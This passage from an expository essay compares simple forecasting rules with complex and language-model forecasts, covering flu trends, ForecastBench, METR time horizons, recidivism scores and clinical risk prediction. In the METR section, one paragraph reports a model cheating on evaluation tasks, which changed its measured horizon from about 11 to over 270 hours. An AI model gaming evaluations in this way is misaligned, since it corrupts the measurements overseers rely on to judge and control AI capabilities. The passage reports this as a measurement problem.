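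TabPFN's makers avoid most of this problem by pretraining on synthetic data. Some knowledge of the tests can still leak in through the developers, who see which designs score well. For this reason, one benchmark of 300 datasets now leaves out 26 that developers had used while building such models. Researchers can also look for overlap between training and test data. The forecasting benchmark on which Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 flags 10% of its tasks as possibly leaked for one rival model and 28% for another. Leakage is even less likely with Ebrahim's simulated patients, because they did not exist until he generated them.

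The usual way to check that a language model has not already seen the test answers is to confirm that they were released after its training data ended. Gao and colleagues used survey data released in October 2024 and a version of ChatGPT-4 whose training data ended in April 2023. They had to trust that OpenAI had not updated the model since, and relied partly on interviews with current and former employees. The survey has also followed the same families since 1968, so the training data may include information about earlier rounds. Pretraining is meant to teach the model general patterns from those rounds, such as that married engineers tend to own their homes, but recalling a particular family's answer would invalidate the test, and a release date can't fully rule that out. Forecasting benchmarks such as ForecastBench avoid this problem by using questions about events that have not happened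 yet.

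## Forecasting when conditions change

Questions about events that have not happened yet also test Gigerenzer's claim that simple rules work better than complex models in a changing world. A forecaster's past cases always predate the event, so every real forecast is an out-of-population test. The results depend heavily on whether the complex model can use the newest data, as the simple rule usually does.

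### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries and combined them in a weighted sum. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. In 2007 and 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that forecasts can correlate highly with outcomes and still have large errors. For example, forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, but each forecast is 10 too low.

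After the model missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, Google increased the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. Google revised the model twice more and shut it down in 2015.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google's estimates with the recency heuristic, which here repeats last week's official figure. They used every week with a Google estimate, from March 2007 to August 2015. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. The CDC revises its figures after releasing them, so the last column gives the errors using the figures as first released, for the weeks where those are available.

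| Method | Error with final figures | Error with first-release figures |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 1.80 | 1.94 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Recency heuristic | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on last week's figure | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The skill score of Google's model depends heavily on the baseline. It is 79% (1 − 0.38/1.80) against a rule that always predicts zero, but −90% (1 − 0.38/0.20) against the recency heuristic. The heuristic was also closer to the truth in most weeks in all ten regions of the country.

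The heuristic clearly beat Google's model, but it used last week's official figure, which Google's model did not. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether searches would have helped a model that used both. It also doesn't show that having nothing to estimate is an advantage. The regression in the table estimates two numbers, a starting value and a weight for last week's figure, and updates them every week. It tied with the heuristic on the final figures and beat it on the first-release figures, which are the ones a forecaster would have had. On the first-release figures, the regression's error was still larger than the heuristic's in more than half of the weeks, so its lower average must come from weeks in which the heuristic was far off. The damped trend described earlier did better than both on the final figures, with an error of 0.17.

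Google's model was also faster. The CDC publishes each week's figure on the Friday of the following week, so the heuristic can't make its forecast before then, while Google updated its estimate every day. On a Tuesday, a health official could have had a rough estimate from Google or an official figure from two weeks before.

The heuristic's success also depended on choosing the right past figure to repeat. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tried repeating the figure from the same week a year earlier, which is just as simple and allows for the seasons. That rule's error was 0.73, almost twice Google's, and it missed the swine flu too.

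### How large a change has to be

Castle's analysis, described earlier, showed that the recency heuristic has no bias after an unnoticed shift in the average. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite this as an example of the heuristic's robustness. But bias is only part of the error, and the hospital example shows the drawback of avoiding bias this way.

Suppose weekly admissions vary around an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and the correlation between one week and the next is 0.5. While the average stays at 100, the best linear forecast from last week's figure is halfway between that figure and 100. Its expected squared error is 300, compared with 400 for the recency heuristic. Then the average jumps to 150. The halfway forecast is now 25 too low on average, which adds 25² = 625 to its expected squared error.

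| Situation | Recency heuristic | Halfway forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The average is still 100 | 400 | 300 |
| The average has risen to 110 unnoticed | 400 | 325 |
| The average has risen to 150 unnoticed | 400 | 925 |

The heuristic is worse after the small shift and much better after the large one. For any correlation below one, the two methods tie when the shift equals the standard deviation, which is 20 here. (Neither can foresee the jump itself.)

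How long the change goes unnoticed matters as well. With a jump of 50, the heuristic loses 100 in every week when the model is up to date and gains 525 in every week when it isn't. It therefore comes out ahead if the model is out of date more than 16% of the time. In general,

share of weeks out of date > (standard deviation / size of shift)²

A hospital that re-estimated its average soon after the jump would bring its error back to about 300 and have little use for the heuristic. So a change favours the recency heuristic only if it is large compared with the usual ups and downs and the people running the model are slow to notice it. Google's engineers were slow. They first revised their model only after it had missed an epidemic, and the revision left the average error at 0.38.

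### Customers, banks, elections and sales

Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a comparison by Sherden in which economists forecast stable quantities, such as government spending, better than simple heuristics did. The heuristics did better on volatile quantities, such as interest rates, and the two were about equally accurate on economic growth, which is in between in volatility. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a simple trend model forecast cases in Austria more accurately than the combination of three complex models that the government's expert advisers used.

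The hiatus rule for spotting lost customers did as well as or better than a statistical model at the three companies described earlier. A later study by Artinger and colleagues covered 60 datasets on events that might happen again, such as purchases, hospital stays and terrorist attacks. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, the hiatus rule predicted these more accurately than logistic regression and random forests. This is stronger evidence, because random forests are harder to beat and the datasets come from several fields. But the rule uses the time since the last event, which is probably the most informative single cue, so its success may be due more to that cue than to ignoring the others.

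Bank failures should be a hard case for complex models, since financial crises are rare and differ from one another. Aikman and colleagues built a fast-and-frugal tree after consulting economists at the Bank of England and used it to predict which banks failed in the 2008 crisis. Katsikopoulos and colleagues, two of whom worked on the tree, say that it "performed competitively" with logistic regression, which does not mean it did better. Aikman and colleagues published the tree in 2021, so hindsight could have influenced their choice of cues, even though they tested the tree out of sample.

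Allan Lichtman's 13 "keys" to American presidential elections show how little a run of successes can prove. Lichtman derived the keys from the elections of 1860 to 1980 and has used the same set since 1984. Katsikopoulos and colleagues (2022) credit him with predicting every winner since then, including Donald Trump in 2016, when polls and statistical models favoured Hillary Clinton. In 2024 he predicted that Kamala Harris would win, and she lost. In 2000 he predicted a win for Al Gore, who won the most votes but not the presidency. Counting that as a success means judging the keys by the popular vote, which Trump lost in 2016, so Lichtman has been right in nine of eleven elections by either standard. A rule with a 75% chance of being right in each election would get at least nine of eleven right almost half the time.

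In 1979 Makridakis and Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 time series, such as sales and economic figures, and found that simple methods predicted better than complex ones. Many statisticians didn't believe the result, so Makridakis organised competitions in which they could enter their own methods. The early competitions gave similar results. Green and Armstrong later collected 97 published comparisons, in which complex models had 27% more error on average than simple ones.

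More complex methods have won later competitions. The fourth, held in 2018, compared 61 methods on 100,000 time series. The winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a simple method that gives more weight to recent values. Katsikopoulos and colleagues still count this competition as further support for simple models. Boosted trees won the fifth competition, in 2020, which used daily sales at Walmart.

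The winners of both competitions trained their models on many series. One product's sales history is short and noisy, but thousands of products share the same weekends, holidays and price cuts. Ben Taieb and Taylor, who commented on the flu study, suggested that models trained across many datasets might beat simple heuristics even in rapidly changing environments. Katsikopoulos and colleagues called this an excellent question for further research. The Walmart result supports the suggestion for retail sales, where other products have already gone through much of the same kind of change, but a new virus or a financial crisis may have no such precedent.

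### Language models and superforecasters

Language models were trained on more varied data than any of these models, and ForecastBench tests them on events that have not happened yet when they answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, gives them 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are about figures in public databases, for example whether the number of riots in the Philippines will increase. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and other forecasting sites, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The human comparison group consists of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

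In autumn 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language model, GPT-4.5. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system, which combines several language models with automated news searches, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

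The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions two years later, so the comparison relies on the adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts, but the institute itself acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

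The forecasting site Metaculus avoided the problem in an early 2026 tournament by giving humans and bots the same 99 questions at the same time. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, a team of the ten best bots scored −1.25 against ten professional forecasters, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In both sources, the best AI systems have come close to expert forecasters, whether or not they have fully caught up.

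In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is related to the recency heuristic.

### Copying the market price

Each ForecastBench market question includes a strong baseline: the market's estimate, or price, from the day the question set was built, ten days before the forecasts are due. Forecasters on the main leaderboard can see this price. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

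Copying a prediction market's price is a simple one-cue rule, but the price combines information from many people. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. Someone who thinks the event is 50% likely will buy at 36 cents, which pushes the price up, and someone who thinks it is 20% likely will sell, which pushes it down. The price ends up reflecting polls, news, statistical models and private knowledge that the person copying it has never seen. The flu heuristic also used very little information directly, but it relied on doctors who report their cases to the CDC. Neither rule would be useful if other people had not first gathered and combined the information.

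A prediction market may not always do much better than a crude rule. In sport, a model based only on home advantage and the teams' win-loss records does 0.8 percentage points better than one based on home advantage alone. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the prediction market does just 0.4 points better than the model that uses both.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested how many forecasters on ForecastBench do better than the market, using the benchmark's own scoring, which subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question. With 527 entries, a few would appear to beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied a standard correction for multiple tests. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

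Dominus describes these 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but the benchmark scores forecasters against the price on the day the forecasts are due, which reflects ten more days of news. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the later price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the one in the question had 0.0843, so someone who copied the price in the question would also look worse than the market. Dominus also calculated this copier's score on the leaderboard's index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50.

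| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Copying the price in the question | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than someone who copied the price in the question. That is a fairer count than the 442, although it doesn't allow for chance. The last two rows of the table are more informative because they compare the same models on the same questions with and without the price. The models barely beat a rule that always answers 50% when they weren't given the price. They did much better when they had it, but on average their changes to the price made it less accurate.

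Cassi's system and the superforecasters may be exceptions. Tested on their own, both were significantly better than even the later price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus defends singling them out on the grounds that other people had named both before the analysis. That defense works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison group from the start, but less well for Cassi's system. The institute had named it because it ranked high on market questions, and many of the same questions would have counted again in August. Cassi's system still needs to be tested on questions that resolve later.

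Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a separate analysis of ForecastBench's data, supports the general picture. It measures how much adding a forecast to the market price improves predictions. Adding the superforecasters' forecasts multiplied the probability given to the actual outcome by about 1.09 on average, which would raise a probability of 60% to about 66%. For language models, the factor was about 1.001, and it did not rise between 2024 and 2026. The human figure comes from a single round of questions, and Vaticinus builds forecasting systems itself. The analysis also found that language models with research tools did somewhat better than those without them, though Vaticinus considers this result fragile.

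In some cases, a language model does add something to the market price. In *TimeSeek* (2026), seven of ten models beat the market on questions with a price close to 50%, but the models did badly when the price was close to 0 or 100%. Dominus found the same pattern on ForecastBench, where half the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether a company will mention a certain word when it presents its earnings. Combining the price with a language model's forecast predicted better than the price alone. These results favour the statisticians' approach of starting from the price and adjusting it a little, more when it is near 50% and hardly at all when it is near 0 or 100%.

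A system that copies the market price also can't detect when the market is wrong. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based figures. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at times below 90%. One decision proves little, but the test illustrates the difference between matching a market and having information that its price doesn't reflect. A company that wants forecasts on questions with no market would learn little from a model's score on questions where the model could see the price.

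### Forecasting the progress of AI

AI has changed quickly, so its progress should be a good test of forecasting methods. The simplest serious method is to assume the recent trend will continue. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues drew a straight line through language models' Brier scores and projected that the models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, four months before the central estimate.

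The choice of scale affects such a forecast because a trend that is straight on one scale curves on the other. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, a later straight line through the Brier scores reached parity in March 2027, while a line through the same results on the new index reached it in May 2027.

Experts did not clearly do better. Bastani and colleagues mention a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected parity to take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* thought that "the last bit of improvement is going to be brutally hard for AI". Astral Codex Ten's post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* credits people who extend lines on graphs, and says they had long predicted parity for 2026 or 2027.

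Experts' long-range forecasts are harder to check. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large expert survey with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median in a survey a year earlier was 2060, so at least one of the two dates must be more than six years off. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for judging its methods.

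The most closely watched trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds on half its attempts. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in late November. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that she forecast that month that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. She based this on the long-run trend and her suspicion that progress had sped up.

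The trend could have given several forecasts, depending on the period used to measure it. According to ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the horizon had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. If the horizon was five hours in late November 2025, these rates imply the following horizons for the end of 2026.

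| Forecasting rule | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recency heuristic (no further progress) | 5 hours |
| Long-run trend | About 18 hours |
| Trend of 2024 | About 22 hours |
| Trend of 2025 | About 38 hours |

By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her own forecast much too conservative. Repeating the last value worked well for flu, which rises and falls, but it was the worst rule here because AI capabilities had risen for years. The recent trend looked better than the long-run one, which fits the idea that old data lose value when conditions change. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, too wide to show which trend was right.

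In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data were compatible with a plateau. They first fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, and it rose fastest in June 2025. An S-curve like this is at half its final height when it rises fastest, so it could never exceed twice its June 2025 value. Even in January 2026, no model had a measured horizon longer than about five hours, so the ceiling had to be below roughly ten hours. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which is above that ceiling, though its wide confidence interval leaves some doubt.

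Their main model is harder to refute. It treats a language model's ability as the product of two parts, the basic model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, each following its own S-curve. When one part slows down, rapid growth in the other can make the total still look exponential. In this account, the basic part began to slow in November 2024 and the reasoning part was due to slow in June 2026. The forecasts stay close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then level off.

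Ge and colleagues' curves fitted the past horizons more closely than METR's exponential. This is weak evidence, because their main model has more parameters and they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They also measured error in the horizons, which gives most of the weight to the newest models, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present the plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, not as a firm forecast.

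The latest measurements favour the trend. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, but it covers less than five months after the two forecasts diverge. Ge and colleagues also said that a new breakthrough could keep growth going, so they could attribute continued progress to one. The trend's supporters are assuming that breakthroughs will keep arriving as often as they have so far.

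Choosing between trend lines is difficult when the measurements are so uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes an extreme case from June, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. By then the long-run trend implied about 10 hours and the 2025 trend about 15, so how METR treated cheating mattered far more than which trend was used. METR did not consider any of its three estimates of the horizon robust.

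The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. However, a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

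The time-horizon trend also comes mostly from tasks whose results a computer can check. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Extending the trend to this kind of work assumes that progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that require judgement.

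## Predicting crime and illness with simple scores and language models

Flu rates and AI capabilities are hard to forecast mainly because conditions change. Even in a stable world, it can be hard to predict whether a particular person will commit another crime or die in hospital, because people with identical records often have different outcomes. If a simple score does as well as a complex model on such a task, either the complex model is using its information poorly and a better model could predict more accurately, or the information is so weakly related to the outcome that no model could do much better.

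### Two cues against 137

COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear model with two cues was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, which has 137. The two cues were age and the number of previous convictions, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

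The data came from Broward County, Florida, where journalists had collected the COMPAS scores of 7,214 defendants and their arrests over the next two years. Dressel and Farid also recruited people online, with little or no expertise in criminal justice, to judge 1,000 of these defendants from short descriptions. The majority view of 20 people was right for 67.0% of the defendants, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. Police rearrested 47.6% of the 1,000, so a rule that always predicts no rearrest would have been right for 52.4%.

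COMPAS seems to work roughly like a linear regression and is not a large learned model, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts. Its tie with the two-cue model therefore suggests that more than a hundred further cues added almost nothing, but doesn't show what a more flexible model could do. The tie with laypeople may also be specific to this test. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found nearly the same result under similar conditions, but statistical models beat people on three other datasets.

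Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, checked whether COMPAS and the laypeople made the same mistakes. Both were right for 49.0% of the defendants, only COMPAS for 16.2%, only the laypeople for 15.9%, and neither for 18.9%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 81.1% of the time. But the defendants in these groups overlapped in age and number of previous convictions, so these features gave little indication of which to trust. Where the two disagreed, the best combined model had an AUC of only 0.60, or 0.59 without COMPAS.

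The Fragile Families Challenge tested many more methods, using data from a study that has followed thousands of US families since the birth of a child around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports that 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including whether a family would face eviction. Some teams built on social theory, while others gave a computer as many variables as possible. The best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a regression with four cues. One team's poor choice of method can't explain the result, since so many teams took part, but they all relied on the same families and survey questions.

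*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the results are hard to compare across outcomes because 21% of cases in the training data involved a layoff but only 6% an eviction. Predicting the base rate for every case gives a Brier score of 0.166 for layoffs and 0.056 for evictions. A skill score of 5% would therefore mean lowering the Brier score by 0.008 for layoffs but only 0.003 for evictions.

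### Noise ceilings

A noise ceiling is the best score any method could achieve with a given set of cues. Suppose records divide 1,000 released prisoners into two groups of 500. In the first group 30% will reoffend and in the second 60% will, but nothing in the records distinguishes the people within a group. Predicting that nobody in the first group will reoffend and everybody in the second will is right for 350 people in the first group and 300 in the second, or 65% overall. No method can do better with these cues, however much data it is trained on.

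The other scores have limits too. If p is a person's true risk given the cues, the lowest possible Brier score is the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.225 here. Predicting the base rate of 45% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.2475, so even a perfect model would have a skill score of 9%. Its AUC would be 0.65.

A new cue can raise the best possible accuracy. If an interview split the second group into 250 people of whom 90% will reoffend and 250 of whom 30% will, that limit would rise from 65% to 75%. So an outcome may look unpredictable only because nobody has recorded the right information.

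*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* uses the term "learning error" for the avoidable part of a model's error, which combines the bias and variance described earlier. If a simple and a complex model tie, both may have reached the ceiling, or both may have the same learning error. With a few yes-or-no cues, an evaluator can estimate the ceiling by grouping people with identical cues and counting how often their outcomes differ. With 137 cues, hardly any two people match, so the evaluator must rely on indirect signs, such as many different methods levelling off at the same score.

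Reoffending scores do show this pattern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, and they describe the evidence that machine learning beats older methods as mixed. They suspect this is because courts mostly record a few simple facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. Machine learning tends to gain most from text, audio and video.

But a tool already in use may be less accurate than it could be. Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi, a logistic regression with 43 cues, since 2009. For *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) assembled data on 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi was fitted on. They built scores that add up small whole-number points and tested them on everyone released in 2019. The new scores were significantly more accurate than RisCanvi.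 Since they were no more complex, the improvement probably came from more data and better fitting. Singh and Castillo also found many different sets of points that were about equally accurate, which is common when outcomes are noisy.

### Language models with the same information

A language model's training data may include information about crime or disease that a small dataset lacks. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) gave three language models, including GPT-4o, descriptions of the 1,000 Broward County defendants. None was more accurate than the laypeople, and the best almost matched COMPAS, but only if the description included the defendant's race. All three predicted reoffending too often. These models are now old, but the dataset is public, so they might have been helped by memorising some of the outcomes.

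Adding a photo made the models more accurate, even though the photos came from a face database and did not show the defendants. Mallari and colleagues think the models answer differently when given any image. An evaluator who saw only the higher accuracy might have concluded that faces reveal criminality.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) tested whether a language model could add anything to recorded cues. They used data on 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, DC, whose cases courts had randomly assigned to judges. They first asked GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, whether each person would reoffend. It answered no for everyone, which is a trivial rule. They then asked it which person in each pair was more likely to reoffend, and counted how often it chose each person.

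The language model compared only people whom a random forest had rated as similarly risky, so it could help only by using information the forest had missed. Its choices did not significantly improve on the forest's predictions. Its explanations mostly cited past arrests and convictions, which did not predict rearrest in this sample. The model had apparently applied a pattern that holds elsewhere. However, all the recorded cues were weak, so the data may also have limited how well any method could predict rearrest.

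In *REACT-LLM*, a broader comparison from medicine, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models on seven outcomes for intensive-care patients, using two sets of records from a Boston hospital. They trained six standard models, with default settings, on 6,600 patients. They gave the language models each patient's record as text, but no examples to learn from. Both kinds of model then made predictions for the same 600 patients. The table gives AUCs for five of the outcomes in the older set of records.

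| Outcome | Share of patients | Logistic regression | Best of the six fitted models | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 27% | 0.908 | 0.909 | 0.870 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 14% | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.523 |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 47% | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.689 |
| Hospital stay over 14 days | 29% | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.712 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 70% | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.646 |

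The language models came closest to the fitted models when predicting death, where general medical knowledge should help most. On readmission, 13 of the 15 language models had an AUC below 0.5, so they ranked patients slightly worse than chance, possibly because they gave the highest risk to the sickest patients, many of whom died in hospital and so could not be readmitted. A fitted model can learn this pattern from the data. Only one language model, a version of Gemini, beat every fitted model on any measure, with a slightly higher score for precision and recall on early intensive care.

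These results count against using a language model without local data when thousands of labelled cases are available. They don't show how a language model would compare with a regression trained on 50 patients. The language models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Logistic regression was the best of the fitted models for three of the seven outcomes, which suggests that more flexible models could add little predictive accuracy on these datasets.

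A newer model did better at predicting how long cancer patients would live. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol short descriptions of patients with one of five types of cancer. They compared its predictions with those of random forests for survival data, trained separately for each cancer type and each of two hospital groups. For lung cancer in one hospital group (1,562 patients), the average error was 2.35 years for the language model and 2.16 for the forest. For prostate cancer in the same group, the language model's error was smaller, at 5.52 years against 6.58.

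But the language model was worse at ranking patients for every cancer type in both groups. For prostate cancer, it ordered 75% of comparable pairs correctly, compared with 82% for the forest. The two measures can disagree because a forecast can be roughly right on average without distinguishing between patients, as when a rule gives everyone the base rate. The errors in years are also uncertain because many patients were still alive when the data ended. The second group's records were private, so memorised outcomes are unlikely to explain the results there.

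*LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (Maliha and Kabir, 2026) reports 92.8% accuracy for a random forest and 60% to 80% for GPT and Gemini models in predicting heart disease, but the comparison is weak and misleading. The study tested the forest on about 238 patients (a fifth of 1,190) and the language models on a different set of only 30. With 30 patients, a score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%. A language model also wrote the patient descriptions from the same table that the forest used, so they contained no new medical information.

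Training can remove some of the language models' weaknesses. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked an open-weight model to reason before predicting whether patients would die. It gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.9998 for all 3,228 patients, which is almost useless for deciding who needs help first. They then trained a language model on patient data to set out the evidence for each outcome and give a probability without first choosing an outcome. Across five benchmarks, its average score for precision and recall was 3.5% higher than that of the best specialised neural network. Lack of local training, and not just the use of a language model, therefore seems to explain part of the earlier gap.

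### Information that is only in text

Language models should have their largest advantage when useful information has not been recorded in a table. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies 982 women and 1,649 men in low-security correctional facilities in the US Midwest. As part of their therapy, residents sent one another short written messages that praised good behaviour or corrected bad behaviour, about 123,000 in the women's unit and 83,000 in the men's units.

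Nath and colleagues used BERT, a small language model that predates the chatbot era, to turn the messages into 768 numbers per resident. They combined these with the information recorded before entry and used a lasso regression to predict who would return to prison within three years. Predictions from the recorded information alone had an AUC only slightly above 0.5. Adding the text raised the AUC by 23% to 31%, and training BERT further brought it to between 0.70 and 0.72.

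This is the clearest case here for a learned model of text, since take-the-best can't use a message until someone has turned it into a cue. But the recorded information was an unusually poor baseline. It included the total from a 54-question risk survey but not the individual answers, and it predicted far worse than similar information usually does. An AUC of 0.72 is also within the range of ordinary pretrial tools. The messages therefore made up for poor recorded information, but we don't know whether they would improve predictions based on better information.

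The improvement also doesn't show that a language model was needed to read the messages. A classifier that counts words, or even a count of the corrections each resident received, might capture much of the same information. The test used residents who were not in the training data but lived in the same facilities, so it did not measure how well the predictions carry over to a different population.

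Lowe and colleagues' other two datasets support the idea that text makes the difference. For 19,053 algebra students described only by a table, GPT-4o mini's predictions improved the precision of a trial's estimate about as much as adding 3% more students would have. The researchers also asked the model to judge scientific papers from their titles and abstracts, to help predict how often other researchers would cite them. For 393 papers in *Science*, this improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. Although the tasks also differ in other ways, both used the same model.

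### Letting a language model read and a fixed rule decide

A hospital can use a language model and a simple score together. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested one such design with six clinical calculators, including the qSOFA sepsis rule and the HEART score for chest pain. A language model finds the cues in a doctor's notes, and ordinary code calculates the risk category.

The language model labels each cue as present, absent or unknown and copies the words that support its answer. If those words don't appear in the notes, the code changes the label to unknown. The code then works out which total scores are still possible. A HEART score from 0 to 3 means low risk and one from 4 to 6 means moderate risk. Suppose a patient has two points and the result of a blood test worth up to two more is missing. The total could be anything from 2 to 4, so the system prompts the doctor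 for the result. If the patient had no points, the total could be at most 2, and the system would classify the patient as low-risk without the test result.

Vera Zúñiga tried this on 1,200 invented patients, with a simulated doctor answering the questions. Using a small Claude model, the system put 99.4% of patients in the right category and asked an average of 0.92 questions per patient. Asking about every missing cue was just as accurate but took 1.78 questions per patient. Treating missing cues as normal lowered accuracy to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category.

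A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, did as well as the combined design when it handled the whole task itself, with 99.6% accuracy. It did better on messy notes (99.8% against 98.6%) and worse when the simulated doctor sometimes gave wrong or incomplete answers (83.5% against 87.0%). The advantage of the combined design is therefore its fixed decision rule more than its accuracy. Anyone can inspect the rule, and it never gives an answer before the category is settled.

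Real notes were less complete, and only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to determine the HEART category. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the category that the full score would give, so a system that calculates HEART perfectly will still be wrong about a patient's risk whenever the score is wrong.

### When past decisions change the outcome

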